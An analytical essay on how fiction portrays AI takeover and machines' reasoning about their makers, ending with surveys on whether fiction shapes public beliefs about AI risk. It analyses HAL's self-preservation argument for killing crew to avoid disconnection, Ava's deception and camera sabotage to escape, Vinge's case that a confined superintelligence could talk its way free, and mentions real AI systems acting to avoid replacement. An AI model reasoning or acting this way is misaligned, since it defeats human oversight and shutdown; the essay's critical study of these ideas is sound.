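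| *Colossus* | Two, which merge | Soon after activation | Its builders gave it missiles | Its builders made it impregnable |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | Three, which merge | Once the networks are sophisticated enough | Military networks, then no explanation | Only its prisoners are left |
| *Golem XIV* | Several, which stay separate | No particular moment | It doesn't want power over people | It stops talking to people of its own accord |

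The number of machines matters because rival machines might restrain one another. In Jones's novel, America and the Soviet Union build Colossus and Guardian to deter each other, but the computers join forces almost as soon as they make contact. Jones assumes that two machines built to prevent war would have more in common with each other than with their owners. They might equally have disagreed about which country to disarm first. A single machine is also easier to write about, because the story needs only one voice and one villain.

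A sudden awakening is also good drama, and it leaves people no time to prepare. Lem disputes the idea that the awakening would be sudden in the first sentence of the foreword to *Golem XIV*, which compares finding the moment when the abacus reached Reason to finding the moment when an ape became human. "The Last Question" suggests that people could lose control even if machines improved gradually. Nothing sudden happens in it for trillions of years, but people still lose control because at every stage it makes sense to let the machine do a little more.

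Asimov is also the most careful of the five about what knowledge can achieve. AC is incomparably more intelligent than Multivac but still can't answer the question because it doesn't have the data. It needs everything there is to know about the universe, and then a "timeless interval" to work out how it all fits together. Brown's machine controls the weather almost as soon as it is switched on. The two stories differ on whether thinking alone is enough or a machine must also collect observations and build things, which takes time and gives people a chance to notice.

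The off switch fails for a different reason in each story. Dwar Ev has a switch within reach but is too slow to use it. Forbin helped design a system without a usable one. In "The Last Question", a family travels to a new planet in a ship that a computer called Microvac steers and powers. They could presumably find a way to turn it off, but that would strand them between the stars. People who depend on a machine this much have lost some of their control over it, even if it would let them switch it off.

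### Why the language is religious

One explanation comes from the theologian Rudolf Otto, who used the word "numinous" in *The Idea of the Holy* (1917) for the experience of something mysterious and overwhelming that both terrifies and attracts people. C. S. Lewis later illustrated it with an example. If you hear that there is a tiger in the next room, you feel afraid, but if you hear that there is a mighty spirit there, and believe it, you instead feel a mixture of wonder and a sense of your own smallness.

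Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, applied this to machines in a 2007 article. According to Pintér, Geraci argued that stories present intelligent robots as gods or demons, sometimes both in the same story, because people expect technology to save them but also fear it will damn them. He thought this mix of hope and fear was central to how the public imagines the future of AI. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci extended the argument to non-fiction. He compared Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world with the predictions of Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human minds leave their bodies for a better life in machines.

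Geraci's description closely fits Colossus, which offers an end to disease and threatens mass killing in the same speech. It fits the other four less well. AM inspires only dread, and Ower reads it as an inversion of the Christian God of love. AC offers almost nothing but salvation, and Golem inspires mainly curiosity. Dread and hope both appear in these stories, but most of the stories emphasize one or the other.

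In *"Blessed by the Algorithm"* (2020), Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, examined tweets in which people used that phrase when a computer system had brought them luck, such as an empty row of seats on a long flight or a post that suddenly became popular. She linked the tweets to a wider habit of thinking about AI in implicitly religious terms, and took them as evidence against the idea that technological progress makes societies steadily less religious. The systems weren't superintelligent, but they affected people's fortunes in ways that nobody outside the companies running them could see, which may be enough to bring religious words to mind. Many of the tweets were presumably jokes, though, which are weak evidence that people believed they had been blessed.

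One objection is that such readings project theology onto secular stories. Asimov and Lem were both atheists, and the critic Darko Suvin thought that religious thinking had no place in science fiction and that attempts to import it produced only private pseudomyths. Writers may also use religious words because they are the most convenient ones for anything that knows everything and can't be resisted. A writer who gives a computer worshippers may be criticising obedience rather than expressing awe of computers. In the *Star Trek* episode "The Apple" (1967), villagers serve a computer called Vaal that controls their weather, and Captain Kirk destroys it so that they can run their own lives.

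The writers put the religion in these stories themselves. Brown's machine calls itself God, Asimov ends by quoting Genesis, and Ted thinks of AM as a deity. An atheist can use a religious pattern as effectively as a believer. Some people outside fiction have also taken the idea of a machine god literally. In 2017 the press reported that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had founded a church, Way of the Future, to worship an AI.

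This reply seems right about the stories, but it doesn't establish Geraci's claim about the public. That would take evidence about what audiences feel. A scene in "The Last Question" shows how an audience's impression can differ from the text. A father asks Microvac, on behalf of his frightened daughters, how to turn the stars on again. It prints the usual answer, that there is insufficient data. He tells the girls that Microvac will take care of everything, then destroys the slip of paper.

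### How the idea passed between fiction and science

Scientists writing about superhuman machines borrowed from fiction early on. In a lecture in 1951, Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. The best-known version of the argument is by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking and later advised the makers of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He then reasons as follows:

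1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left people far behind.
4. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

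Good remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. Asimov had written about machines that design their own successors as early as 1956.

But Asimov's machines don't explode, and the comparison shows what step 3 leaves out. Suppose the first redesign takes *T* years, and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time of the one before. If *r* is less than 1, the total time for any number of redesigns is always less than

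*T* / (1 − *r*)

If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before (*r* = 1/2), every later generation arrives within four years of the start, at least until the machines reach some physical limit. If *r* is 1, each redesign takes as long as the last, so the machines keep improving but there is no explosion. Something like this happens in "The Last Question", where each generation takes a million years or more. Good showed that a machine could improve its successors, but not that each improvement would make the next one faster. That depends on whether better designers find the remaining problems easier, or whether those problems are harder because the easy ones have already been solved.

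Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in a 1983 column in *Omni* magazine that the arrival of superhuman intelligence would be a kind of singularity, after which the world would pass far beyond our understanding. John von Neumann had already used the word in the 1950s for the effects of accelerating technology. Vinge wrote that humans might be part of the new intelligence if computers amplified their minds instead of replacing them.

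Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He listed several routes. A single computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might "wake up", as in the stories by Brown and Ellison. People might also become superhumanly intelligent through close links with computers or through advances in biology.

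Vinge quoted Good's argument but rejected its condition that the machine be docile. He wrote that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted that people could keep it locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over the years, he argued, a prisoner could surely think of helpful advice that would also set them free. This is a better argument than a bolt of lightning because it explains how the machine could turn thinking into power, by persuading the people who confine it. It still assumes that the machine wants to get out, which Lem had questioned, and that its masters will act on advice they can't check.

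The idea also caused Vinge trouble as a novelist. Early in his career he proposed a story about a human with greatly amplified intelligence, and the editor John W. Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would think of. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge avoids the problem by having almost everyone on Earth vanish while his characters are in suspended animation, so they can only guess at what happened. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), he divides the galaxy into zones, and superhuman minds called Powers can exist only in the outermost one. People who study the Powers call their subject applied theology. Vinge invented the zones so that he could put ordinary characters in a story with godlike machines, but his essay describes nothing that would keep such machines away from people.

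## How do fictional machines reason about the people who made them?

Fictional machines mostly ask what a maker owes the mind he made, what that mind owes him, and whether having made it gives him a right to command it. QT-1 doesn't ask these questions, because he decides that people are too feeble to have made him. In most of the other famous stories, the artificial mind knows who made it.

### Frankenstein's creature and the robots of *R.U.R.*

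In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a student called Victor Frankenstein builds a living being from parts of corpses and runs away as soon as it opens its eyes. The creature is flesh rather than machinery, but later writers have given machines versions of his argument. He learns to speak by watching a family through a crack in a wall, reads *Paradise Lost*, and discovers from notes in Victor's coat pocket how Victor made him. The family drives him away, and he kills Victor's little brother. When he meets Victor on a glacier, he argues roughly as follows:

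1. You made me, so you have duties to me, as God had to Adam.
2. I was good until everyone I met shunned or attacked me.
3. Misery made me violent, and a companion of my own kind would end it.
4. So you must make me a companion, and then I will go away and harm nobody.

The creature also threatens to ruin Victor's life if Victor refuses. This threat doesn't depend on the creature's claim that Victor has a duty to him, and Victor would owe him something even if he were harmless.

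Victor agrees to make the companion, then changes his mind when she is half finished. He reasons that she will be a thinking being who has promised nothing, and might refuse to keep an agreement made before she existed. His point is fair, and it resembles the creature's own complaint, since nobody consulted him either. Victor destroys her, and the creature kills Victor's best friend and his bride. On his deathbed, Victor still says that he was bound to secure the creature's happiness as far as he could, but that his duty to other people was greater.

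The creature in *Frankenstein* resents Victor for abandoning him, but he doesn't object to control. He offers to be docile if Victor does his part.

The robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* resent being controlled at all. A company makes them from artificial living matter and sells them by the million as workers and soldiers. One of them, Radius, refuses to work and says he wants no master. He argues that robots are stronger and more skilful than people and do everything, while people only give orders. Unlike QT-1, Radius accepts that people made him, but he thinks this gives them no authority over him.

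In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, even if the robot Radius is right that people have no claim on the robots' work, he could just stop working. Instead, the robots call humanity a parasite and kill almost everyone. They spare only Alquist, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do. One robot later tells Alquist to read history, explaining that anyone who wants to be like people must kill and rule. But the robots still need their makers, because they can't reproduce and the only copy of the formula for making them has burned. They beg Alquist to rediscover it.

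Helena, the wife of the company's director, has persuaded one of its scientists to make some of the robots more like people. She says she hoped they would understand people better and so hate them less. Her husband replies that nobody hates people more than people do.

### Asimov's Frankenstein complex

Asimov grew up reading stories in which robots destroy their makers, and he was tired of them. He called the fear behind them the Frankenstein complex. In the introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he argued that manufacturers would build safety features into robots, just as they put handles on knives and insulation on electric wires.

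The Three Laws are those features. The first two, which Powell relied on in "Reason", concern harm and obedience, and the Third requires a robot to protect itself. Each law gives way to the ones before it, so a robot must put orders ahead of its own survival. In a Polish essay on the ethics of robots in Lem's fairy tales, Mazur Lejman traces such rules to fear of "living" machines. She counts four laws, because Asimov later added one that protects humanity as a whole.

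Asimov spent decades writing stories in which his Laws of Robotics go wrong. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), scientists who briefly expose themselves to radiation keep losing robots, which rush in to save them and are ruined. The manufacturer therefore supplies some robots whose First Law forbids them to harm people but doesn't require them to prevent harm. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, immediately sees that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to.

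Calvin also has a general argument for why robots need the First Law:

1. All normal life resents domination, and resents it more when the master is inferior.
2. Robots are physically, and to some extent mentally, superior to people.
3. So only the First Law keeps them obedient.

Here Asimov's own expert expresses the Frankenstein complex. The first premise is the doubtful one. Animals that resisted capture left more descendants than those that didn't, which may explain why living things resent domination. Nobody bred robots that way, so a robot could be much stronger than its owner and not care who is in charge.

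In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), the company wants two robots to judge whose orders deserve obedience, so it teaches them to prefer people with better minds, characters and knowledge and to disregard superficial differences of body. The robots discuss which human beings best meet these standards and decide that they do themselves. They reach this alarming conclusion while still obeying the Laws, because the Laws protect "human beings" and the robots have noticed that their makers never defined the term.

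The Laws also don't protect a robot from orders to harm itself. In "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), two young men order a robot called Andrew to take himself apart. He has to obey because the Second Law, which requires obedience, outranks the Third, which requires self-preservation. He is saved only when his former owner's grandson arrives. The Laws address the fear that a made mind will turn on its makers, but not the claim Frankenstein's creature makes on the glacier, that his maker has duties to him.

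### HAL and Ava

HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has no such Laws. HAL reports a fault in part of the ship's antenna. The astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole test the part and find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a small pod, where HAL can't hear them, and discuss disconnecting him, but he reads their lips through the window. He kills Poole and three sleeping crew members, then refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. His reasoning, as he explains some of it to Bowman, seems to be:

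1. The mission must succeed.
2. It can't succeed without me.
3. Bowman and Poole plan to disconnect me.
4. So I have to stop them.

This argument doesn't depend on the machine resenting its makers. It works for any purpose, not just the mission, as long as the machine believes it must keep running to achieve that purpose. Researchers have since tested real AI systems in a similar position, and some acted to avoid being replaced.

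HAL's second premise is weak because he had just misreported a fault. The story also suggests that it is false, since Bowman disconnects him and still reaches the mission's destination. HAL may also have wanted to live for its own sake, since he tells Bowman he is afraid as his mind fails. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, HAL is also unsettled by a conflict between telling the truth, as his makers built him to do, and obeying their order to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole. On that account, the people who gave the orders are largely responsible for what went wrong, and telling the two men the purpose might have prevented it.

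In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2015), Nathan, who owns a search engine company, has built a machine named Ava. He keeps her locked in a glass apartment in his remote house and invites Caleb, one of his programmers, to spend a week finding out whether she is conscious. Ava asks Caleb what will happen to her if she fails the test, and whether anyone tests him and might switch him off. When he says no, she asks why anyone should do it to her, and he has no good answer.

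In *Ex Machina*, the robot Ava plans her escape around what she knows of Nathan, who built her, and Caleb, whom he brought in to test her. Caleb is lonely and would like to rescue somebody, so she behaves as though she is falling in love with him. Nathan watches them through cameras, so she causes power cuts that turn the cameras off and tells Caleb not to trust him. Caleb reprograms the locks so that she can get out. She and another of Nathan's robots stab Nathan, and she leaves the house with Caleb trapped inside.

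In *Ex Machina*, Ava shows what a capable mind might do when deceit is the only way to escape, which doesn't mean that any machine clever enough to understand people will use them. Nathan tells Caleb that the real test was whether she could escape by using him, and Nathan chose him for that reason. Nathan also intended to replace her with a newer model, so honesty would have gained her nothing. Her decision to leave Caleb behind is harder to excuse, though he is also the last person at the house who knows what she is.

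### The debate in "Non Serviam"

The simulated people in Stanisław Lem's "Non Serviam" have much less evidence about their maker than Ava does, since they can't observe him at all. Their debate about him is much more careful than anything in the other stories. The Latin title means "I will not serve", a phrase traditionally attributed to Satan. The story appears in *A Perfect Vacuum* (1971, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław*), a collection mainly of reviews of imaginary books.

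In the version that Lem (1983) published in the Dutch magazine *De Revisor*, the reviewer describes a book by Professor Dobb on personetics, the science of creating persons inside computers. These persons, called personoids, have language and feelings but no bodies. Their world has no space, only a mathematics that unfolds in response to what they do. The reviewer insists that they differ from an ordinary computer that has learned to converse and say "I", which he compares to a billion well-trained parrots. A personoid can die if another drifts too close and absorbs it. The personoids call this evil, so they have a morality before they have a settled view about a god.

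Dobb has run one such world for eight years. More than two thousand years and three hundred generations have passed by its own clock. He never makes contact with its inhabitants. About once a year he slows the machine down and listens to them, which he considers unethical and sometimes shameful, but necessary for science. From the eighth generation onwards, he hears them discuss a single personal creator.

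One personoid, EDAN 197, has rediscovered Pascal's wager. Sublation Magazine quotes the original: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." EDAN's version is that a believer gives up one life at most and may gain eternity, so believing is the better bet. A much later personoid, ADAN 300, replies:

1. The wager is about a God who wants love, gratitude and service, since merely agreeing that he exists would not be enough.
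2. An almighty God could have made his existence as obvious as that of ordinary things.
3. He has not, so a reasonable person can believe in him or not.
4. Where there is no full certainty, there is no full accountability.
5. So a just God may not punish anyone for unbelief.
6. If he does punish unbelievers, he is not perfectly just, and then anything can follow.

Readers quote the fourth step. Mudhammam (2014), in *Poetry, Philosophy, or Science?*, posted it on an atheist forum along with the comparison to a court, which would never convict people for denying something that may not exist. The step is false as a general rule, because a hunter who fires into a moving bush without knowing whether a person is behind it is accountable if he hits somebody. But the hunter put another person at risk, whereas unbelief can hardly hurt an almighty God, who in this case also chose to hide the evidence.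 ADAN can therefore use a narrower rule, that nobody deserves punishment for an honest and harmless mistake about something the judge has concealed. This rule is much harder to reject and is enough for step 5.

ADAN supports the step with game theory, but he makes a mistake. He says that demanding full accountability under uncertainty destroys the symmetry of the game and makes it non-zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, another loses. But a game can be non-zero-sum and still be symmetric and fair, as when two people trade and each prefers what they get to what they gave.

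Step 6 is the weakest. A companion essay in De Revisor identifies the logical rule behind it, that a contradiction lets you prove any conclusion. But a God who punishes honest doubters contradicts only the description "perfectly just". Without that description, there is no contradiction, and someone deciding how to bet also has to consider an unjust God, who may be quite predictable.

Whether the wager survives can be worked out. Let *a* be the probability that there is a creator who rewards only believers, *b* the probability that there is one who rewards only honest doubters, *R* the value of the reward, and *c* the cost of a life of service. A creator who treats both groups alike makes no difference to the choice. So believing is the better bet only if

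(*a* − *b*) × *R* > *c*

If *a* and *b* are equal, the left side is zero and service is a waste, however large the reward. If *a* is even slightly larger, a large enough *R* makes belief worthwhile. ADAN has shown that creators who are just drop out of the sum. He hasn't shown that vain creators are no more likely than creators who prefer doubters, so he hasn't refuted EDAN. He also objects that this policy sacrifices what certainly exists for the sake of someone who perhaps does not. That makes *c* larger, but an unlimited reward still outweighs it.

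ADAN's second argument is about obligation, and it does better because it doesn't depend on any odds:

1. Gratitude for being created assumes that it is better to exist than not to.
2. Nobody can show this, because someone who doesn't exist can be neither helped nor wronged.
3. Whoever wants love must first make it certain that he exists, and God has not.
4. So nothing is due to God, whether love, hate, gratitude or reproach.

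Philosophers dispute the second step. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that causing someone to exist can benefit that person, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. Even if Parfit is right, a benefit that the recipient didn't ask for, and that the giver provided for his own purposes, hardly obliges the recipient to serve him for life. Dobb made the personoids to study them, so the conclusion seems to stand, at least about service.

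Another objection is that God may want faith to come before logic. ADAN answers that giving people a logic and then requiring them to sacrifice it would be untidy work. He bases morality on an agreement among those present, "be to me as I am to you", and says it would hold with or without a God.

Lem also wrote about a machine that makes the opposite mistake to the personoids, who have a maker but can't establish it. Christianity Today's *And They All Said the Same* (1978) retells his tale of Mymosh, a machine with no maker, formed by accident when a jug falls on some scrap. Mymosh sees his reflection in a puddle, finds himself perfect and is certain that somebody good must have made him.

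### What Dobb owes the personoids

In his afterword, Dobb accepts ADAN's argument, at least as applied to himself. He can speed up the personoids' time, change how they perceive, or destroy them, but he doesn't think this power entitles him to anything. He imagines attaching a large extra unit to the computer as an afterlife, where he would reward the personoids who had believed in him and torment the rest, and says anyone would call that monstrous. A colleague has suggested that Dobb prove his existence to them. He won't, because it would look as if he wanted a response, and any response he can think of would make him ashamed.

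Dobb admits that he doesn't love the personoids. The university has to pay for the electricity, and his superiors will sooner or later tell him to switch the machine off, which will end the personoids' world. He promises to delay this as long as he can, and calls it no more than his duty. ADAN had suspected that God might not be almighty, in which case he would deserve something like pity. ADAN was right, since Dobb can rebuild the personoids' universe but can't keep the machine running indefinitely.

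The blog post *Personetics* (2005) reads Lem as certain that the created owe their creator nothing, and relatively ambivalent about what the creator owes them. ADAN's argument gives a reason for this. If nobody can be helped by being created, nobody can be wronged by it either, so he rules out reproach as well as gratitude. His morality of mutual agreement doesn't cover Dobb either, because the personoids can do nothing for him or to him.

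Dobb's duties must therefore have another source. He thinks experimenters are doubly responsible, for creating these minds and then for confining them in an experiment. Some of his colleagues claim that the two worlds are on equal terms because neither needs the other. Dobb calls this sophistry, because there is no doubt about who made whom and who shut whom in. His view is close to the first premise of Frankenstein's creature, but here the maker states it. It also covers what happens after creation, when ADAN's point about people who don't yet exist no longer applies.

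By that standard Dobb has already done badly. His computer holds only a hundred personoids, and the reviewer mentions in passing that the "demographic surplus" has been liquidated from time to time. Rothfork (1984), in *The Ghost in the Machine*, an essay on Lem's robot stories, asks whether a conscious machine would have rights, so that switching it off would be murder. If so, murders have taken place through much of the previous eight years, and the day Dobb dreads will differ mainly in scale. Lem judged the maker of the real world by a similar standard. In an essay on another of Lem's books, Rothfork quotes him as saying he was an atheist "for moral reasons" and thought you could judge a creator by his creation.

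### Resentment and obligation

These stories lead readers to expect that a mind able to understand its makers will resent their control. Radius supports this and Calvin argues for it, but the other cases are less clear. The creature wanted more attention from Victor, HAL's mission was enough to turn it against the crew, and Ava's behaviour fits hatred and cold planning equally well. ADAN never met his creator, yet he understands him better than any of the others understand theirs, and he feels no resentment. Most of these characters turn against people because people treat them badly or threaten to frustrate their purpose. A machine might resist control without resenting it, as HAL perhaps did, so building a machine without resentment would solve only part of the problem of controlling it.

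The other expectation is that creators owe something to what they make. Victor and Dobb both admit this, although neither does much about it. The obligation depends heavily on the creation having feelings, which a fiction writer can stipulate. Lem's reviewer does so when he separates personoids from talking parrots, since a machine that only parroted speech would not be owed an afterlife or continued electricity. The two expectations can also conflict, because someone who fears that a machine will resist wants a reliable off switch, while someone who thinks it is a person has to ask what would justify switching it off.

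### Are these stories about machines?

Many critics read these stories as being about people, with the machine standing for a slave, a worker or a child. There is good evidence for this reading. "Robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. In *R.U.R.*, which Čapek wrote three years after the Russian Revolution, the robots issue a manifesto to the robots of the world. As early as 1824, George Canning, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that freeing slaves at once would be like raising up the creature in a "recent romance", *Frankenstein*, with a man's strength and a child's reason. Asimov's Susan Calvin calls an obedient robot "slavish". Mazur Lejman notes that Lem, in one of his fairy tales, calls robots the descendants of metal beings who fled the "house of bondage", the Bible's phrase for Israel's slavery in Egypt.

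The critic Ellen Moers read *Frankenstein* in the 1970s as a story about birth. Mary Shelley had lost a baby in 1815 and dreamed that it came back to life, and she wrote a novel about a parent who flees from his newborn. On this reading, the creature argues that his creator has duties to him for the same reason that any parent has duties to a child. *Ex Machina* can be read differently, as a film about a man who builds women and locks them up.

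If this is right, it explains why fictional machines so often resent their masters. Slaves and exploited workers had every reason to resent theirs, and writers copied the resentment along with the situation. The stories would then be poor evidence about what a real machine would want, since nobody has to build a machine with a slave's desire for freedom. Audiences could still expect real machines to be resentful, because a viewer can learn to fear robots from a story meant to be about factory workers.

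The slavery reading fits some stories much better than others. Lem's personoids do no work for Dobb, their creator, who only wants to listen to them. Lem used them to argue about God, but he also explained how they differ from a talking computer, and he gave Dobb a budget and an employer. HAL has a servant's job and manners, yet a programmer could accidentally create the conflict between his orders and his truthfulness. His story can be about slavery and also describe a problem that a real machine might have.

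## Does fiction change what the public believes about AI risk?

Fiction probably doesn't change most people's beliefs about AI risk by much. Science fiction fans are not clearly more afraid of AI than anyone else, and reminding people of killer robots in films hardly changes their answers to survey questions. But these findings are mostly about recent viewing and brief reminders. Nobody has measured how decades of stories about robot uprisings have affected a whole population, and doing so would be very hard because almost nobody has grown up without them.

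Most of the research also predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In March 2020, 59% of Americans had heard only a little about AI and 13% had heard nothing, according to a University of Delaware press release about a survey, *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020). Fiction should influence people most when they know little else about a subject. If it made little difference then, there isn't much reason to expect a larger effect now, although the same films may seem more relevant to people who talk to a computer every day.

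### What people feared before ChatGPT

*Scary Robots*, published by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal in 2019, reports an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. The researchers wrote a one-sentence description of each of the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had drawn from 300 works. For uprising, the sentence was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us." Respondents said whether they had heard each idea in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it, and how likely they thought it was to come true. They rated their feelings and the likelihood on scales from 1 to 10, and the table counts only answers from 1 to 3 and from 8 to 10.

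| Idea | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |

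Even two of the scenarios described as hopes, dominance and gratification, worried more people than they excited. People were slightly more concerned about machines replacing them at work or in friendship than about machines overpowering them. But the description of obsolescence combined jobs, relationships and socialising, so we can't tell which of these people had in mind. The sentence describing the uprising scenario is also milder than the word "uprising" suggests. Someone who agreed that computers might become "more powerful than us" could have been thinking of computers beating people at chess, so we can't conclude that 30% of British people expected a rebellion.

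The survey can't show where these ideas came from, because its question about hearing them grouped films with news and conversation, and it didn't ask how much fiction people watched or read. The closest evidence comes from an open question that asked people to describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 25% mentioned robots, but only 14 people, about 2%, mentioned fiction. Six of them named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because its title was in the question, and two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues say this is too few to support a conclusion.

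They also found that more men (48%) than women (39%) had heard the uprising idea, and suggest this may be because science fiction was aimed at adolescent boys for most of its history. That is a reasonable guess about how the idea spreads, but people can hear an idea many times without believing it.

American respondents mentioned fiction more often. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked 1,936 people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. This was the March 2020 survey described in the press release. About 11% named something from science fiction, most often *The Terminator* or Skynet, the series' computer system that tries to exterminate humanity. The researchers classed 13% of answers as "Pandora's box" responses, such as AI taking over, spying on people or destroying jobs. Only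 1% of people gave both kinds of answer.

Support for AI was lower among people who gave a Pandora's box answer, but people who mentioned science fiction supported it about as much as everyone else. Evidently, a film can be the first thing someone associates with AI without reducing their support for it. Some of those who typed "Terminator" may also have been joking.

### Are science fiction fans more afraid?

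Science fiction fans seem more enthusiastic about AI, going by simple percentages. The University of Delaware reported that 67% of frequent viewers wanted more AI development, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch science fiction. Paul Brewer, who led the research, found this fascinating because films so often portray AI negatively.

Most of the difference disappeared when Brewer and his colleagues compared people with similar politics, education, income, news habits and other traits. Among similar people, those who watched science fiction nearly every day scored only about 0.12 points higher than those who hardly ever did, on a scale from 0 (strongly opposed to AI) to 4 (strongly in favour). That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Traits like these probably explain most of why fans view AI more favourably. Someone who follows technology news, for instance, may like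 both AI and *Star Trek*.

Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of the same people again about six months later, which is a better test because it shows whose opinions changed. They estimated that support among daily viewers rose by about 0.06 points relative to support among people who hardly ever watched, with a margin of error of roughly 0.18 points either way. So half a year of daily science fiction is unlikely to have lowered viewers' average support by much more than a tenth of a point. But any effect of the previous thirty years of viewing was already part of people's answers in March, so comparing March with September can't reveal it.

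Supporting AI also doesn't necessarily mean thinking it safe, since a person can want more research because the risks worry them. The open answers are more useful on this point, and they show that people who watched more science fiction were no more likely than others to give a Pandora's box answer.

The effect of viewing seems to depend on what else people do. Among those who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans ended up more favourable than people who didn't watch it (2.89 points versus 2.30). Fans who regularly talked about technology with friends and family ended up much less favourable than fans who never did (1.77 versus 2.65). Talking about technology made little difference to people who watched no science fiction.

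Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly positive about AI at the time, led fans to treat the menacing films as exaggerated. Conversation may have had the opposite effect because frightening films are more fun to talk about. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers had not predicted the result about conversation and had no record of what anyone said. These combinations, together with a similar pattern for news and conversation, explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's attitudes, and the researchers rightly warn against making too much of them.

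For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. From a list of things AI can do, 228 people (about 19%) ticked "take over the world" and more than half ticked "replace human jobs". People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. They were more likely to believe that AI could replace jobs, but so were people who got their information from the news.

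Many summaries of this survey emphasise another result, that people who think films and television depict AI realistically are more likely to believe in takeover. The abstract says the relationship between beliefs about fictional AI and beliefs about real AI is significant at "p < 0.5", a misprint for the usual threshold of 0.05 given in the body of the article. At 0.5, half of all results due to chance alone would count as significant.

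The takeover result doesn't seem to pass that threshold either. Of the 455 people who found AI in entertainment realistic, 108 (24%) believed in takeover, compared with 33 (19%) of the 175 who found it unrealistic. The article gives a *p*-value of 0.005, but a standard chi-square test on these counts gives about 0.19. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

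The other results in the same analysis are more reliable, and they suggest optimism rather than fear. Excluding the undecided, 83% of those who found fictional AI realistic were optimistic about the future of AI, compared with 64% of those who didn't. Those who found it realistic were also much more likely to think they could have an affectionate relationship with an AI. In *Her*, a man falls in love with his operating system, and 54% called its AI realistic, compared with 35% for the *Terminator* films and 29% for *The Matrix*. Nader and colleagues didn't establish whether people's views of AI or their judgments of the fiction came first. Someone who already thinks people could love machines will presumably find *Her* more realistic for that reason.

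A team that surveyed 1,015 American adults in February 2024 tried to distinguish watching a film from being absorbed in it. They asked about mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) and terraforming (making other planets habitable), neither of which exists yet. Respondents said whether they supported developing each technology and whether they thought anyone was likely to do so.

After the researchers allowed for absorption, the amount of science fiction people watched predicted only support for mind uploading. Absorption predicted support for terraforming and the belief that both technologies were likely. This fits the idea that a story has to draw people in before it can make a future seem probable. People who watched more science fiction were more favourable to mind uploading even though television often makes it horrifying. In an episode of *Black Mirror*, for example, a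 man keeps uploaded minds imprisoned as servants.

But the survey only partly separates watching from absorption. The researchers counted anyone who watched science fiction less than a few times a month as not absorbed at all, so their measure of absorption partly measures watching. They also questioned everyone only once, and someone who already hopes to live on Mars may find films about Mars more absorbing. They didn't ask about losing control of AI, and the same method might give a different result for that fear.

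### Reminders of killer robots

Political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an experiment on this question in 2018 and later described it on the website Good Authority. They gave 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, several of which featured killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. They also asked what people thought about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making the decision. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so they had just been thinking about robots in films when they gave their opinion, and the other half answered them afterwards.

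The order made no significant difference overall. How much this excludes depends on the size of the groups. If each contains 500 people and about half of them oppose the weapons, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.062

or about 6 percentage points. A result near zero would therefore make it unlikely that the reminder shifted opinion by ten points. It would still be compatible with a shift of three or four, which in a country with over 250 million adults is around ten million people. If the true effect were five points, an experiment of this size would miss it about two times in three. "No significant effect" here means no large effect.

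The result also shows only that a list of titles has no large effect. Films that people had seen before the experiment could already have influenced both groups. The experiment tests whether reminding people of those films changes their answers, and it can't show what people would think if nobody had ever made *The Terminator*.

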